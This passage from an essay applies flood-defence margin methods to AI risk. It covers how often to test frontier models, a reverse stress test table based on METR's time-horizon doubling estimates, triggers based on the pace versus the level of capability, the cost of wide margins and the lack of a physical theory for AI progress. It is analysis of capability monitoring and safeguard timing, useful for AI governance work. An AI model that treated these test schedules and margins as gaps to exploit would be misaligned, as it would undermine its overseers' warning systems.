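Testing more often reduces the growth that a margin must cover, and it requires no theory. At an 89-day doubling time, capability grows about 4.1-fold between tests six months apart, 2.0-fold over three months, 1.4-fold over six weeks and 1.2-fold over three weeks. Each doubling of the number of tests therefore brings a smaller reduction. Rushed tests may also be worse, which is why Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six.

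A reverse stress test can show which part of an AI margin would fail first. Suppose harm begins at a time horizon of 40 hours, the latest test measured 4 hours, and the next test is six months away. The table shows how short the doubling time would have to be for this tenfold margin to run out before safeguards are ready.

| True horizon compared with the measured one | Time to respond | Doubling time at which the margin runs out |
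|---|---|---|
| The same | 72 days | 76 days |
| Twice as long | 72 days | 109 days |
| The same | 6 months | 110 days |
| Twice as long | 6 months | 157 days |

If the doubling time is 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, the margin would be too small in every row but the first. In the last row, it would be too small even at the slower estimate of 131 days. The developer can't do much about the doubling time, but it can prepare safeguards earlier and improve its tests.

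Developers and regulators can also watch for a break in the trend, but a trigger based on the pace of progress reacts slowly. If the doubling time falls from 131 days to half that, the time horizon will take 131 days to reach twice its expected level. With a twofold measurement error, the break is hard to see before then, by which time the horizon has grown fourfold. A trigger based on the level of capability is safer because it goes off sooner when progress speeds up, whatever the cause. It still needs a stable test, and METR has had to change its tasks several times more often than tide gauges are replaced.

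### The cost of excess margins

A margin can also be too large. *Optimal design of flood defence systems in a changing climate* (Voortman and Vrijling, 2004) weighs risk against cost under several climate scenarios to choose flood defences. For the levee on the stable river, each extra unit of height cuts the yearly chance of a flood by about a twentieth. Suppose a unit costs $1 million, a flood costs $1 billion and the levee lasts 50 years. Ignoring interest, extra height is worth its price until the yearly chance of a flood falls to about 1 in 2,500. If a unit costs $10 million, extra height stops being worth its price at about 1 in 250.

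Even a small extra margin can cost enough to affect the choice of standard. In Washington, D.C., a structure that should meet the 1% standard in every year until 2080 needs about 0.3 metres more height than one that should meet it on average from 2020. Buchanan and colleagues put the cost of that extra height at around $5,000. They suggest the cheaper standard may be better where money for flood protection is scarce.

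In AI, the main drawback of a larger margin is lost time. A developer that widens its margin from 7.7-fold to 14.5-fold, while its models' horizons double every 131 days, will have to act about four months earlier. If acting means pausing, the developer gives up four months of useful applications and perhaps its lead over less careful competitors. If it means starting work on safeguards, the developer gives up far less, and it would have needed most of that work anyway. This is a good argument for using a wide margin for precautions that sacrifice little and a narrower one for those that sacrifice more. But no one can calculate the best margin as engineers do for a levee, because estimates of both the harm and its probability differ so widely.

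### The lack of a physical theory

A stronger objection to borrowing these methods is that AI projections have no equivalent of the tested physics behind climate projections. The sea-level projections that Buchanan and colleagues used add up separate contributions from warming water, glaciers, ice sheets and land movement, many of which researchers can check against measurements. AI forecasters have found regularities, such as the steady growth of time horizons, but have no comparable account of why these regularities hold or when they should end.

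The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the sea-level projections also relied on expert judgement about the ice sheets, and the theory of maximum rainfall turned out, after 75 years of use, to have weak foundations. Planners can choose methods that need less theory. A reverse stress test only requires them to understand how a system could fail, and an adaptive plan needs a forecast that covers only the time it takes to respond.

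However, an adaptive plan depends on change being slow compared with the response. At the fastest rate in the Environment Agency's table, 18.4 millimetres a year, the sea would take 27 years to rise by 50 centimetres. No one has established a similar upper limit on the speed of AI progress. If horizons double every 131 days, a sudden jump between two tests equal to one year of progress would use up a 6.9-fold margin.
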